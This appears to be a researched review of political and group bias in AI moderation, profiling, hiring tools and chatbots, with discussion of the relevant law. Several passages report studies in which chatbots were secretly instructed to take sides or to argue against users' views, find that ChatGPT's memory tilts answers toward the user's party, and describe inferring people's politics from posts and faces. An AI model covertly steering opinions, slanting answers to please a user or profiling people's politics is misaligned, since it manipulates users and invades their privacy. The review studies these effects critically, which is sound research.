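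All five services also often missed hate that contained no slurs or group names, especially when it targeted LGBTQ+ people. Test sentences built from a template that pairs a group's name with an obvious insult would not reveal this weakness.

### Why test sentences are not enough

Most of the evidence about political groups comes from paired tests with invented sentences, such as "All Christians are" followed by a stock insult. Few people post sentences like these. Real posts contain jokes, quotations, coded language and replies to other people, and platforms may also consider user reports or an account's history. Invented sentences also can't show how often each side breaks the rules, which affects how many of its posts a fair system would remove.

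An automated filter can remove more posts from one political camp than from another even if its error rates are identical for both. For example, a filter might catch 70% of the posts that break a rule and wrongly remove 1% of the rest, whoever wrote them. If two camps each write 10,000 posts, and 8% of the first camp's posts break the rule compared with 2% of the second's, the filter removes 560 + 92 = 652 posts from the first camp and 140 + 98 = 238 from the second, a ratio of 2.7 to one.

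Bias could produce the same total, so nobody could tell the two situations apart by counting removals. If only 4% of the first camp's posts broke the rule, but the filter also wrongly removed 3.9% of the camp's harmless posts, it would still remove 652 posts in total.

Records from real platforms show unequal treatment. *Power Echoes* (2026) cites research finding that platforms were prone to remove posts by conservatives, transgender people and Black people. In *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested whether differences in behaviour could account for the political gap. They studied 9,000 Twitter users from October 2020, half of whom had shared a pro-Trump hashtag and half a pro-Biden one. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group (Mosleh, 2024, *Social media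 users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences*).

The Trump group had also shared about four times as many links to low-quality news sites. To check whether "low quality" just meant conservative, Mosleh and colleagues had both professional fact-checkers and politically balanced groups of ordinary people rate 60 news sites. The difference appeared with either set of ratings. A politically neutral rule against sharing unreliable news would have affected more Trump supporters than Biden supporters.

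This is a good reason not to treat the suspension gap as proof of bias, but it doesn't prove that Twitter was neutral. Links to poor news sites are only a rough measure of whatever led Twitter to suspend an account, and some bias could have widened an existing gap. Mosleh and colleagues acknowledge they cannot rule this out. They also studied politically active users, who may not resemble other Americans, at a single point in time.

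A later study, *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025), used Community Notes instead of professional fact-checkers or Twitter's own moderators. Community Notes is a system on X (formerly Twitter) that relies on agreement between users with diverse views. These users flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats. The researchers found no meaningful excess of Republicans among X's users, but the party whose members posted more or attracted more attention could still receive more flags.

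In *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media*, Chang, Druckman and colleagues (2025) examined how more than 13 million Twitter users shared messages from members of Congress between 2009 and 2019. A standard classifier rated the messages liberals shared as more toxic than those conservatives shared. A platform that used this classifier to enforce a neutral rule against toxicity could therefore remove more of what liberals share, while a rule against unreliable news would remove more of what conservatives share.

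The classifier behind the toxicity result may have overrated the toxicity of words that liberals tend to use. A fairer test would have a politically balanced group of raters score a random sample of real posts, including those the platform left up, without knowing the writers' politics. Researchers could then check whether the platform removed equally bad posts at the same rate for both sides.

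## Can AI systems work out a person's politics and act on it?

Removing party labels from posts doesn't fully hide the writers' politics, because what people write about other subjects can also reveal their political views. Language models can pick up these clues without special training. There is much less evidence on whether AI systems then treat people differently because of their politics.

### Clues in ordinary posts

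*LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and a small Llama model on users of two websites. On Debate.org, 3,511 people had listed themselves as Democrats or Republicans. Reddit users don't state a party, so the researchers picked about 2,000 whose comments were well received in a forum for conservatives or one for Democrats, then removed those two forums from the data. The models read the remaining text, guessed each writer's party and rated their own confidence from 1 to 5.

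A single text revealed little about a user's politics. Guesses improved when the researchers combined a user's texts, and the best method was usually a majority vote among only the texts on which the model was most confident. Suppose a model guesses "Democrat" for six of a user's posts with low confidence and "Republican" for two with high confidence. This method would label the user a Republican, even though most of the guesses were "Democrat". The table gives GPT-4o's F1 scores, which measure accuracy. Random guesses would score about 0.5 and perfect guesses 1.

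| What GPT-4o judged | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| One non-political text | 0.619 | 0.606 |
| A user's non-political texts combined | 0.685 | 0.799 |
| A user's political texts combined | 0.750 | 0.829 |

On Debate.org, the model could infer people's politics from arguments about religion almost as often as from arguments about politics (0.742), followed by science (0.698) and health (0.687). Sports, music, fashion and films were less revealing. Words associated with the model's confident guesses included "Tesla", "boomer" and "Taylor Swift". Members of both parties used some of the most useful words, such as "abortion" and "minimum wage", about equally often, so the model must have relied on how people used them.

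Posts in non-political forums can still be political, such as a post about abortion in a health forum. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the test after filtering out texts with political content, and report that accuracy remained strong. A more serious limit is that everyone in the data had declared a party or was popular among its supporters. Independents and people who seldom discuss politics are probably harder to place, and the models could not answer "neither". But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better.

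The best conventional classifier scored 0.612 on single Debate.org texts about a mix of political and other topics, not far below GPT-4o's 0.647. But a conventional classifier has to learn from labelled examples, while GPT-4o needed only a prompt, so people with no labelled data and little expertise can now attempt this kind of profiling.

Models also represent political party internally. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in a Llama model's activations that separates the parties. Given one Republican and one Democratic tweet, a score along this direction would rank them correctly 94.5% of the time. Strengthening or removing the partisan component while the model wrote also shifted its output. Politicians make their party clear in public as part of their job, so the 94.5% figure is weak evidence of how well a model could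 identify an ordinary user's politics.

### Reading politics from faces

An older and more disputed line of research uses photographs. *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images* (Kosinski, 2021) used Facebook and dating-site profile pictures of 1,085,795 people in the United States, Canada and Britain. An existing face recognition program turned each cropped face into 2,048 numbers, and a simple statistical model learned to predict from them whether the person identified as liberal or conservative. Given two Americans from the dating site, one liberal and one conservative, the model identified which was which 72% of the time. Accuracy fell to 68% when the two were of the same age, sex and ethnicity. People are right about 55% of the time in similar tasks.

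Picking between two faces is easier than classifying one. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, 72% accuracy on pairs corresponds to about 66% on individuals when the groups are the same size. Classifying real users would be harder still, because Kosinski left out roughly half of the dating site's users, who called themselves centrist, didn't know or chose some other label.

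It is also unclear what the program detected. Liberals tended to face the camera more directly and were more likely to look surprised, but predictions based on head position, expression, glasses and facial hair together were only 59% accurate on the Facebook pictures, compared with 73% for the program. Kosinski acknowledges that better measurements of such temporary features might explain the whole result. *Using deep learning to predict ideology from facial photographs*, a follow-up by other researchers, pointed out that no study had yet mapped which parts of the pictures the programs used.

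*Facial recognition technology and human raters can predict political orientation from images* (2023) used standardised laboratory photographs of 591 people with neutral expressions. With age, sex and ethnicity taken into account, the program's predictions correlated with political orientation at 0.22, explaining about 5% of the variation. Human raters did almost as well (0.21). The program's large lead over humans in the 2021 study may therefore have come partly from how people choose and pose for their own pictures, though the two studies measured accuracy differently.

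Andrews, Smart and Birhane (2024), in *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*, place such research in the tradition of physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from the face. They accept that the programs find real patterns, but object that a pattern can come from how researchers collected and labelled the pictures, and that such studies draw conclusions about faces without ruling this out. Kosinski had already argued that the cause matters little for privacy, since people can't easily control every revealing feature of a photograph. That is a fair point about privacy, but accuracy of about two in three would be a very poor basis for decisions about individuals.

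### Why political bias might be harder to remove

Peters argues that algorithms are more likely to pick up political bias (by which he means unfair treatment because of political orientation) than sexism or racism, and that developers will find it harder to remove. He notes that job applicants may list campaign work or political publications on their CVs, and that about 43% of US recruiters look at applicants' social media, where a single slogan can reveal a person's politics. Software that processes the same material can use the same cues.

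People discriminate by political party. Most participants in Iyengar and Westwood's scholarship experiment, described earlier, favoured their own party's student. Some of the CVs signalled race instead of party, and race had a weaker effect. Peters also cites an experiment by Roth and colleagues, in which shared politics influenced ratings of job applicants even when raters had information about the applicants' qualifications.

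Peters explains this by a difference in social norms. Open contempt for women or for a racial group carries a heavy social penalty in most settings, while politicians are applauded for insulting their opponents. Some of this hostility is useful, because it gets people involved in politics and gives marginalised groups a way to protest. But it extends to settings where politics should be irrelevant. In several surveys, many academics openly said they were willing to discriminate against colleagues with opposing views, and there was little outcry.

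Peters concludes that people who label training data are more likely to act on political prejudice than on sexism or racism, and less likely to notice that they are doing it. Accurate records of past decisions will also contain more political prejudice. Developers may disagree about whether this prejudice is wrong, or not mind when it hurts their opponents. A politically mixed team could catch more of it, but conservatives may feel out of place in Silicon Valley, and people on the radical left may not want to work there.

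Job applicants could once protect themselves from political bias by keeping quiet about their politics. That no longer works if a hiring program can infer their views from what they click on or "like", and Peters thinks this could make algorithmic bias more harmful than human bias.

The evidence that people hold party prejudice is stronger than the argument that software learns it from them. An employer's past decisions may well carry the prejudice into a program trained on them, but a language model learns from many other sources, and its developer can add training against a bias. Political bias also need not be difficult to detect, because a paired test can swap parties as easily as it swaps names. Peters's claim is compatible with sexism and racism being more common in algorithms and more harmful than political bias.

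### Would political labels harden people's views?

*Algorithmic Political Bias Can Reduce Political Polarization* (Peters, 2022) answers an objection from the philosopher Franke, who argued that Peters had missed a further risk. Franke starts from Ian Hacking's observation that people often change to fit the categories others put them in. If hiring programs sort applicants into liberals and conservatives and favour one group, applicants have a reason to display the favoured identity, and moderates have a reason to pick a side. Franke fears that people would then stop switching between parties, which would be a loss because no party stands for everything worth pursuing and swing voters let a country correct its course.

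Peters points out a gap in this argument. People can display an identity to an employer and still vote as they like, because the ballot is secret. He suggests that targeting might fill this gap by changing how people see themselves. In experiments by Summers and colleagues, people who believed that an advertisement for an environmentally friendly product had been aimed at them because of their browsing came to see themselves as "greener" and were more willing to give to an environmental charity. A feed of conservative articles might similarly persuade readers that they are conservative, though nobody had tested this with political labels.

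But Hacking also described people who resist a label and change in order to disprove it. Peters thinks this could often happen with politics. Applicants who can't tell which side a program favours are safest if they seem to have no side. He adds that neutrality is hard to fake convincingly, so some people would become less partisan just because they believed such programs existed.

This reply is in some tension with Peters's point about the secret ballot. If people can pretend to be committed partisans at work and vote differently, they can also pretend to be neutral. He calls the overall effect an open empirical question. Even if polarisation did fall, it would be because people were afraid to hold recognisable views, so the country could also have less freedom of opinion. Peters does not use the effect to defend the bias, which he says has significant ethical drawbacks.

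### Few audits change an applicant's party

The obvious way to test Peters's prediction is to change the party on a CV and nothing else. Very few researchers seem to have done this with language models. When Karvonen and Marks reviewed research on hiring bias in 2025, they cited only one study for political affiliation.

That study is by Veldanda, Grob and colleagues (2023), in *Are Emily and Greg Still More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*. They took 334 real résumés from IT workers, teachers and construction workers, gave them new names, and added a sentence such as "I am proud to actively support the Democratic Party through my volunteer work", or the same sentence with the Republican Party. Then they asked GPT-3.5, Google's Bard and an early Claude whether each résumé suited a job category. The main measure was

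party gap = P(yes | right category, Democrat) − P(yes | right category, Republican)

Claude favoured Democrats. GPT-3.5 favoured them only for teaching jobs, where the gap was 30%, and Bard favoured neither party. None of the three showed a detectable gap by race or sex.

This is roughly what Peters would predict, since the models lacked the biases that society condemns most strongly but showed a more tolerated one. But Claude also marked down pregnant women and women who had taken maternity leave, despite strong norms against doing so. A simpler explanation is that developers had trained the models against the biases they expected people to test for, as Veldanda and colleagues suspect they did for race and sex.

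The party gap was no longer significant when the models first summarised each résumé and then judged the summary. GPT-3.5 left the applicant's party out of at least 87% of its summaries. These omissions can't fully explain the result, because the researchers found little sign of bias even in summaries that kept the sensitive details. They suggest that a summary helps a model focus on what matters for the job.

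All these models are obsolete, few applicants would write such a sentence, and judging whether a résumé suits a category is not the same as hiring. The result therefore shows that party bias can occur, but not how common it is now. Newer experiments did not test for party bias, though they easily could have. Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, had 20 models choose between two people in 24 kinds of decision, including mortgages, asylum claims, layoffs and deportation, but varied only sex and ethnicity. Adding party labels to the same files would show whether a model favors Democrats or Republicans in decisions such as lending and deportation.

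There is better evidence that party labels affect how models judge statements. In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024), models rated statements as more positive when they were labelled as coming from Austria's Greens or Social Democrats, and as more negative when the label named the centre-right People's Party or the far-right Freedom Party. Human coders in an earlier experiment had reacted only to the Greens and the Freedom Party. This matters for Peters's argument because developers increasingly use models to label training data, so a model's party bias could enter another system even if no one involved is prejudiced.

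### What ChatGPT does with its memory

Chatbots can also adapt their answers to a user's politics. ChatGPT can draw on past conversations, which may reveal views the user never stated. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) tested this by using ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions to give it remarks from invented personas. The remarks implied a political outlook without naming one, and ChatGPT's reasoning and vocabulary shifted to match it.

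Invented personas may be more consistent than real people. The Princeton audit described earlier is more informative because its 160 participants used their own accounts. The CITP Blog reported the results in November 2026. In the last four days before the midterm elections, a browser extension sent each participant's questions to ChatGPT twice with memory on and twice with it off. Participants told the researchers their politics, but the researchers did not pass this on to ChatGPT.

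The repeats were necessary because ChatGPT never gives exactly the same answer twice. The researchers calculated

memory effect = (average slant gap between answers with and without memory) − (average slant gap between two answers in the same setting)

If memory made no difference, the two gaps would be equal on average. The first was larger by 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on the graders' seven-point scale. Turning memory on moved answers by 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party, whether Democratic or Republican.

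The graders found that ChatGPT openly told people how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. Otherwise the slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, since their sources and tone barely changed. A user would find that hard to notice without seeing the other version of the answer.

The average shift is very small, far below what Törnberg and Schimmel found when users declared their party, but an average can hide large individual effects. A shift of 0.08 points (roughly 0.10 standard deviations here) could mean that every answer moved slightly, or that one answer in 25 moved by two points and the rest not at all. Some answers did move a long way. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got a balanced answer without memory (0) and a recommendation of the Democratic candidate with it (−3). A Republican in Ohio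 who asked about drug prices got an answer that leaned Democratic without memory (−1.5) and a balanced one with it (0).

The audit can't show that ChatGPT inferred anyone's party. Some users may have stated their party in earlier conversations, and ChatGPT may have responded to a user's job or interests without representing the user as a Democrat or a Republican. The researchers call the analysis preliminary, and the statistical evidence for a shift towards the user's side is weaker (p < 0.05) than the evidence that memory changes the slant (p < 0.001).

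### Governments that check political speech

Bias is harder for people to avoid in a government's visa decisions than in an AI system's answers. In March 2025 Axios reported that the US State Department would use AI to help review foreign students' social media accounts and revoke the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. The reviews were meant to find support for a designated terrorist group, but to do that the software has to interpret political speech about Israel and Gaza.

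The checks have since spread to more people. In August 2026 the department was preparing to vet the accounts of foreign journalists and of some workers from Canada and Mexico, according to an internal memo obtained by The Daily Signal, a conservative news outlet. The department would not confirm the memo, but its official X account shared the story. *US to vet social media of foreign journalists applying for visas* (Lewis, 2026) reports that applicants for many types of visa must already make their accounts public for screening. In *US defends wider social media visa checks* (IANS, 2026), officials say the vetting ensures that applicants are eligible for a visa under US law. These reports are not evidence that AI carries out the checks.

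Critics object mainly to the rules behind the checks. Sledge (2026), in *Rubio Is Trying to Keep Leftists Out of U.S. by Banning Supporters*, warns that a new visa policy on "far-left terrorism" could lead to a crackdown on people who support boycotts of Israel. A separate policy denied visas to foreigners who had worked in fact-checking, content moderation or disinformation research, work the government called censorship. In July 2026 Techdirt welcomed a federal court ruling that, in its account, found that the State Department itself was engaging in censorship.

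An accurate program would simply enforce a one-sided rule, as a moderation filter would. But software can also wrongly flag many people. Suppose that one applicant in 1,000 supports political violence, and that a program flags 90% of those applicants and 2% of everyone else. Among a million applicants, it would flag 900 people correctly and 19,980 wrongly, so about 96% of those flagged would not support political violence.

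Human reviewers could correct many of these mistakes, but only if they had time to read the posts and did not simply trust the program. The program might also make more mistakes about some applicants than others. Moderation classifiers already do poorly with dialect, reclaimed slurs and languages other than English, and visa applicants write in many languages. An outside auditor with access to the program could check it for political bias by submitting matched posts from the left and right, such as equally heated praise for two violent movements.

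## Do biased outputs change what people think and decide?

An audit can show that a model leans left or marks down Black applicants, but researchers have to run experiments on people to find out whether anyone votes or hires differently as a result. Some of these experiments report large effects, but mostly from models that researchers had told to take a side.

### Discussing policy with a partisan model

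In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 149 Democrats and 150 Republicans discuss policy with GPT-3.5. Hidden instructions made the model liberal, conservative or neutral, and the researchers did not tell participants which version they had.

In the first task, participants gave their opinions on obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, before and after talking to a model. On topics that conservatives usually support, the odds of a larger shift towards support were about 2.7 times as high for Democrats who talked to the conservative model as for those who talked to the neutral one. The liberal model reduced support among both Democrats and Republicans.

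In the second task, participants acted as a mayor and divided spare funds among four services, then revised the budget after discussing it with the model. Democrats who used the conservative model cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and gave veterans 5.5 points more. Republicans who used the liberal model cut public safety's share by 6.6 points and gave education 5.0 points more.

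These are big changes for conversations that averaged five exchanges, but the researchers measured them immediately afterward and chose topics that few people had firm views on. The budget task also encouraged people to take advice, and 48% asked for the model's opinion. Even the neutral model moved both parties to the left on topics that liberals usually support, and the liberal model had no further effect. One of these topics was the Lacey Act, an old law against wildlife trafficking, and a plain description may be enough to make most people like it.

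The liberal and conservative models used largely the same persuasion techniques, but the conservative model emphasized safety and veterans' sacrifices, while the liberal one emphasized equity and vulnerable residents.

### Models that nobody told to persuade

In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) studied models' usual political lean. They recruited 935 registered US voters while Joe Biden and Donald Trump were the expected presidential candidates, and 695 of them discussed the candidates' policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo over five exchanges. All three models tended to favour Biden, although the researchers had not told them to persuade anyone.

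Participants divided 100 points between Biden and Trump before and after the conversation. Biden's average share rose from 50.8 to 52.4, and his lead in a simulated vote grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. The lead grew by more than the share mostly because every point Biden gains is one that Trump loses, so a rise of 1.6 points widens the gap by 3.2. The simulated vote also counted anyone who moved slightly off 50 as a Biden or Trump voter.

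The other 240 participants wrote down their thoughts about the candidates without using a model. Compared with them, people who talked to a model moved 1.5 to 2.3 points further towards Biden, depending on the model. The conversations had an effect, but slant may not have caused it. GPT-4 had the largest effect although its answers favoured Biden least, and Llama 3 had the smallest although its answers favoured him most, but these differences between models are within the margin of error. Among undecided voters, however, those who received more pro-Biden answers moved further towards him. A control group that talked to a balanced model would have made the cause clearer.

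*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* describes a more direct test, in which voters discussed a policy issue with a model. Voters moved an average of 3.5 percentage points towards the model's measured position, but this shift came from conversations in which the researchers had told the model to argue for one side. Those conversations moved opinion by more than 10 points compared with ordinary ones. Without such instructions, the researchers detected no effect and could rule out even the smallest effect they had decided in advance to treat as meaningful.

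This is better evidence about unintended slant than Potter and colleagues' result, because it separates ordinary conversations from deliberate persuasion. Both findings may be right, since a model's lean could matter more when people discuss named candidates than when they discuss a single policy.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested the effect of a company secretly trying to steer its users. They built a chatbot that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and paid 3,160 registered voters to use it regularly. After four weeks, they secretly instructed some participants' chatbots to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other participants kept the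 ordinary chatbot. Eight weeks later, some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The covert arguments moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point in the intended direction (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). The single open conversation moved it by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9). On a scale that combined three questions, the effect was 0.034 standard deviations for the covert arguments and 0.36 for the open conversation.

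The effect was weak partly because the chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the people in the covert group had seen any mention of it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's chatbot, but 40% of the covert group still never saw a mention.

The scarcity of covert arguments can't fully explain why the effect was so small, because it was still only an estimated 0.068 standard deviations among people who did receive one. The arguments were also brief, with a median of 54 words per covert conversation in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 per open conversation.

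Timing exaggerates the contrast because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while many people had last seen a covert argument days or weeks earlier. Among participants whose chatbot had an opportunity to discuss basic income in the previous 24 hours, the estimated effect of receiving an argument was 0.14 standard deviations, about two fifths of the effect of the open conversation. In a separate test on the same platform, the effect of a chatbot that praised social media fell from 0.168 to 0.101 standard deviations within three weeks. The open conversation's 21-point effect would probably have shrunk too.

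Participants in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company whose chatbot argued more often or more forcefully might persuade more people, but more users would probably notice.

### Why deliberate persuasion is a poor guide to unintended slant

Models can be very persuasive when told to be. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report that models were more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers across 18,978 conversations. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that models outperformed standard campaign advertisements in experiments with 19,145 people. Costello and colleagues found that models can also argue people into or out of conspiracy theories.

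We can infer little from these results about a model that merely leans to one side. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the models' advantage to how quickly they produce large amounts of information. A model instructed to persuade uses all of that information to support one side, whereas a model with an ordinary lean may present both sides and argue one slightly better. Persuasion experiments also guarantee that the conversation is about politics.

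Another difference is that the chatbots in Velez and colleagues' experiment argued against each participant's own view, while ordinary models often agree with the user. Törnberg and Schimmel found that models gave more conservative answers to people who called themselves conservatives. Much of an ordinary model's influence may therefore be to confirm what its users already think, which an experiment that measures only changes of mind could miss.

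Unintended slant could still have more influence than a covert campaign in some ways. It can affect every political topic instead of just one, and it appears in answers to questions people chose to ask. It could also last for years if nobody noticed. None of these experiments tested that kind of exposure.

### Small effects and shared models

A small effect can change an election if it moves many people in the same direction. Suppose party A would beat party B by 5,020,000 votes to 4,980,000 in a hypothetical election. If 3 million of the voters ask a chatbot about the election, all the popular chatbots lean towards B, and the lean makes one user in 100 switch from A to B, then 30,000 people switch and B wins by 20,000 votes. An effect this small would be hard to detect even in an experiment as large as Velez and colleagues', where the estimate had a margin of error of nearly 3 points.

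The example depends on the chatbots leaning the same way. If half of the users had chatbots that leaned towards A and the other half had ones that leaned towards B, the switches would roughly cancel out, as the influence of rival newspapers might. But there are only a few popular models, and most lean the same way, so fewer switches cancel out. Similarly, a job applicant rejected by one biased recruiter can apply elsewhere, but this helps less if employers use the same biased model.

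It also depends on how many people ask. If only 300,000 voters asked, 3,000 would switch and A would still win by 34,000 votes. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic in which elections and voting made up only about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026. But a large share of people can still have such a conversation. At that rate, someone who had 200 conversations before an election would average about one on elections or voting.

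*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that there is no evidence of AI persuasion outside studies. The lack of evidence counts against very large effects, because campaigns already have access to persuasive models. It is only weak evidence against a shift of half a point, which would be very hard to separate from everything else that affects an election.

### Do people follow biased hiring advice?

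The résumé audits described earlier tested models without human judges, but employers often have a person check a model's recommendations. The University of Washington (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether reviewers correct a model's racial bias. They recruited 528 people online, none of them professional recruiters. For each job, participants had four minutes to choose three of five men to interview. Four of the men were equally qualified, two of them white and the other two both Black, both Hispanic or both Asian. The fifth was unqualified. Anyone who avoided the unqualified man therefore had to choose two men from one group and one from the other.

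The recommendations came from a simulated AI. The researchers gave it a moderate bias towards white men in well-paid jobs by copying the preferences of real embedding models, and reversed those preferences to create a moderate bias in the opposite direction. The table shows how often participants chose more white men than non-white men.

| Recommendations | Well-paid jobs | Low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
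| None | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 49% | 54% |
| Mostly white men | 75% | 70% |
| Only white men | 90% | 85% |
| Mostly non-white men | 25% | 23% |
| Only non-white men | 9% | 14% |

Participants followed the model's recommendations whichever group it favoured. Lead author Kyra Wilson said people accepted the AI's biases "unless bias is obvious", but participants usually followed even recommendations that left out one group entirely.

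The experiment made the advice easy to follow, though, because the four qualified men were about equally good and participants had little reason to prefer any of them. The AI never recommended the unqualified man, so the results don't show whether people would follow a biased model that recommended a worse candidate.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw pairs of real people, chose which one to hire or lend to, and earned money according to how the chosen people had performed in a task. Some received advice from a program that used sex and nationality and strongly favoured men, and others from a program that ignored both. The researchers told participants which program they had and warned that relying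 on the first could lead them to discriminate, but participants were equally likely to follow either program's advice.

The discriminatory program was also more accurate than the fair one (91% compared with 85% for hiring), so participants who wanted to earn more had some reason to follow it. In follow-up interviews, professionals said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. The fair program reduced bias by sex but not by nationality, because people overrode its advice to suit their own preferences.

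Recruiters doing their normal jobs corrected more of the skew. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where a program suggests candidates and recruiters decide whom to contact. They divided women's chance of selection by men's, so a score of 1 means equal chances. The program's top suggestions scored 0.699. Recruiters who ignored the suggestions scored 0.813, and those who looked at them before doing their own searches scored 0.854.

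Recruiters chose when to use the suggestions, so differences between vacancies could explain the gap between the last two scores. Comparing scores within the same 37,070 vacancies avoids this problem. The program's top suggestions for those vacancies scored 0.710, and the candidates recruiters contacted from its list scored 0.791. Neither score proves unfairness, because the measure does not adjust for qualifications.

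Jobindex hides candidates' names, photos and sex, so it is unclear how the recruiters narrowed the gap. They did have more information than Wilson and colleagues' participants, because they saw an average of about 106 CVs per vacancy, the candidates differed in quality, and they could search for others.

### Do warnings or knowledge of AI help?

Neither recognising bias nor knowing about AI gave people much protection in these experiments. In Fisher and colleagues' study of partisan models, 54% of the people who talked to a biased model recognised the bias, but the researchers found no sign that this reduced the model's influence. Democrats who said they knew more about AI than most people were less affected on topics that conservatives support, but there were only 49 of them, and the researchers found little evidence of protection elsewhere.

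In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, neither hiring experience nor familiarity with AI in hiring made a clear difference. Some participants took a test of unconscious racial associations before choosing candidates. This seemed to make them choose candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes about 13% more often, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

Labeling political messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive in an experiment described by Hedrih (2026) in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them*. More than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policy, which moved their opinions by almost 10 points whether the label named an AI or a human expert as the author. This happened even though most participants believed the labels.

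Telling people they are talking to an AI may make it more persuasive. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. They all talked to an AI model, but the researchers told some that it was a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade it.

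A label that identifies text as AI-generated doesn't show which way the text leans, so a warning about slant may work better. Velez and colleagues cite two 2026 papers with more encouraging results. One reports that a brief lesson in AI literacy helped protect people from political persuasion by AI, and the other that models were less persuasive when people perceived them as politically biased. However, a false accusation of bias might also lead people to dismiss accurate answers.

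## What do laws and governments require?

Most laws against discrimination apply whether a person or a program makes the decision. They cover hiring much better than they cover a chatbot's political answers, and governments disagree about whether those answers should have to meet a legal standard.

### Different treatment and unequal effect

Discrimination law covers two main kinds of conduct. The first is treating someone worse because of a protected trait such as race or sex, which is called disparate treatment in the US and direct discrimination in Europe. The second is applying a rule that looks neutral but disadvantages one group without good enough justification, which is called disparate impact in the US and indirect discrimination in Europe.

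A single hiring tool could treat applicants differently or have an unequal effect on them. Suppose a program scores CVs and an employer interviews everyone above a cut-off. If the program gives a CV a lower score under the name Tamika than under the name Todd, it treats applicants differently. Now suppose it ignores names but deducts points for gaps in employment, which women have more often because of childcare. If 300 of 1,000 men and 210 of 1,000 women pass, the women's pass rate is 70% of the men's. Under a rule of thumb that US agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 80% is evidence of unequal effect. The employer can defend the deduction by showing it is related to the job and necessary for the business. Applicants can still win if they identify a less harmful method that would work as well and the employer refuses to use it.

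A paired test that swaps names would detect the penalty for Tamika but not the effect of the deduction. Comparing pass rates can reveal the deduction's effect but miss a penalty based on names. In the earlier shortlist example based on GPT-3.5's scores, Black men's pass rate was 96% of white men's. The rule of thumb would not flag that gap, although the names alone caused it.

In the United States, a claim of disparate treatment generally requires proof of intent, which is hard to apply to a program. An employer that knows its tool penalizes names associated with Black people and keeps using it is easier to sue than one that never checked. EU law doesn't require proof of intent for discrimination claims.

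Correcting an unequal effect can also be unlawful. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust employment test scores or use different cut-offs based on race or sex. The employer in the example could drop the deduction for everyone but not add points for women.

Neither idea gives much protection against political bias in American hiring. Federal employment law does not list party affiliation as a protected trait, so in many states a private employer may reject applicants for their party. California and the District of Columbia are among the places that restrict this. Elsewhere, the preference for Democrats that Veldanda and colleagues found in an early Claude model could be legal.

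### The April 2025 order and the Workday case

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department and the federal employment regulator to stop using the theory of unequal effect to enforce civil rights law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. According to the order, fear of liability pushes employers to consider race and sex to balance their numbers. The counterargument is that many biased programs harm people without anyone intending it, so a rule that covers only intentional discrimination would miss them. Applicants can still sue without the government's help, because Congress wrote liability for unequal effect into the 1991 Act and an executive order can't repeal a statute.

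The most important such case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's recruiting software and that all of them rejected him. Some rejections allegedly came within hours, as Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*. Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate but let the claim of unequal effect proceed. Workday denies wrongdoing.

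A long run of rejections is weak evidence of bias by itself. The plaintiffs cite testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about 7.6 offers per 100 applications. At that rate, an average applicant would have about a one in 2,700 chance of getting no offers from 100 applications. But people who get jobs stop applying, and with so many applicants, some would have a run that long even without bias.

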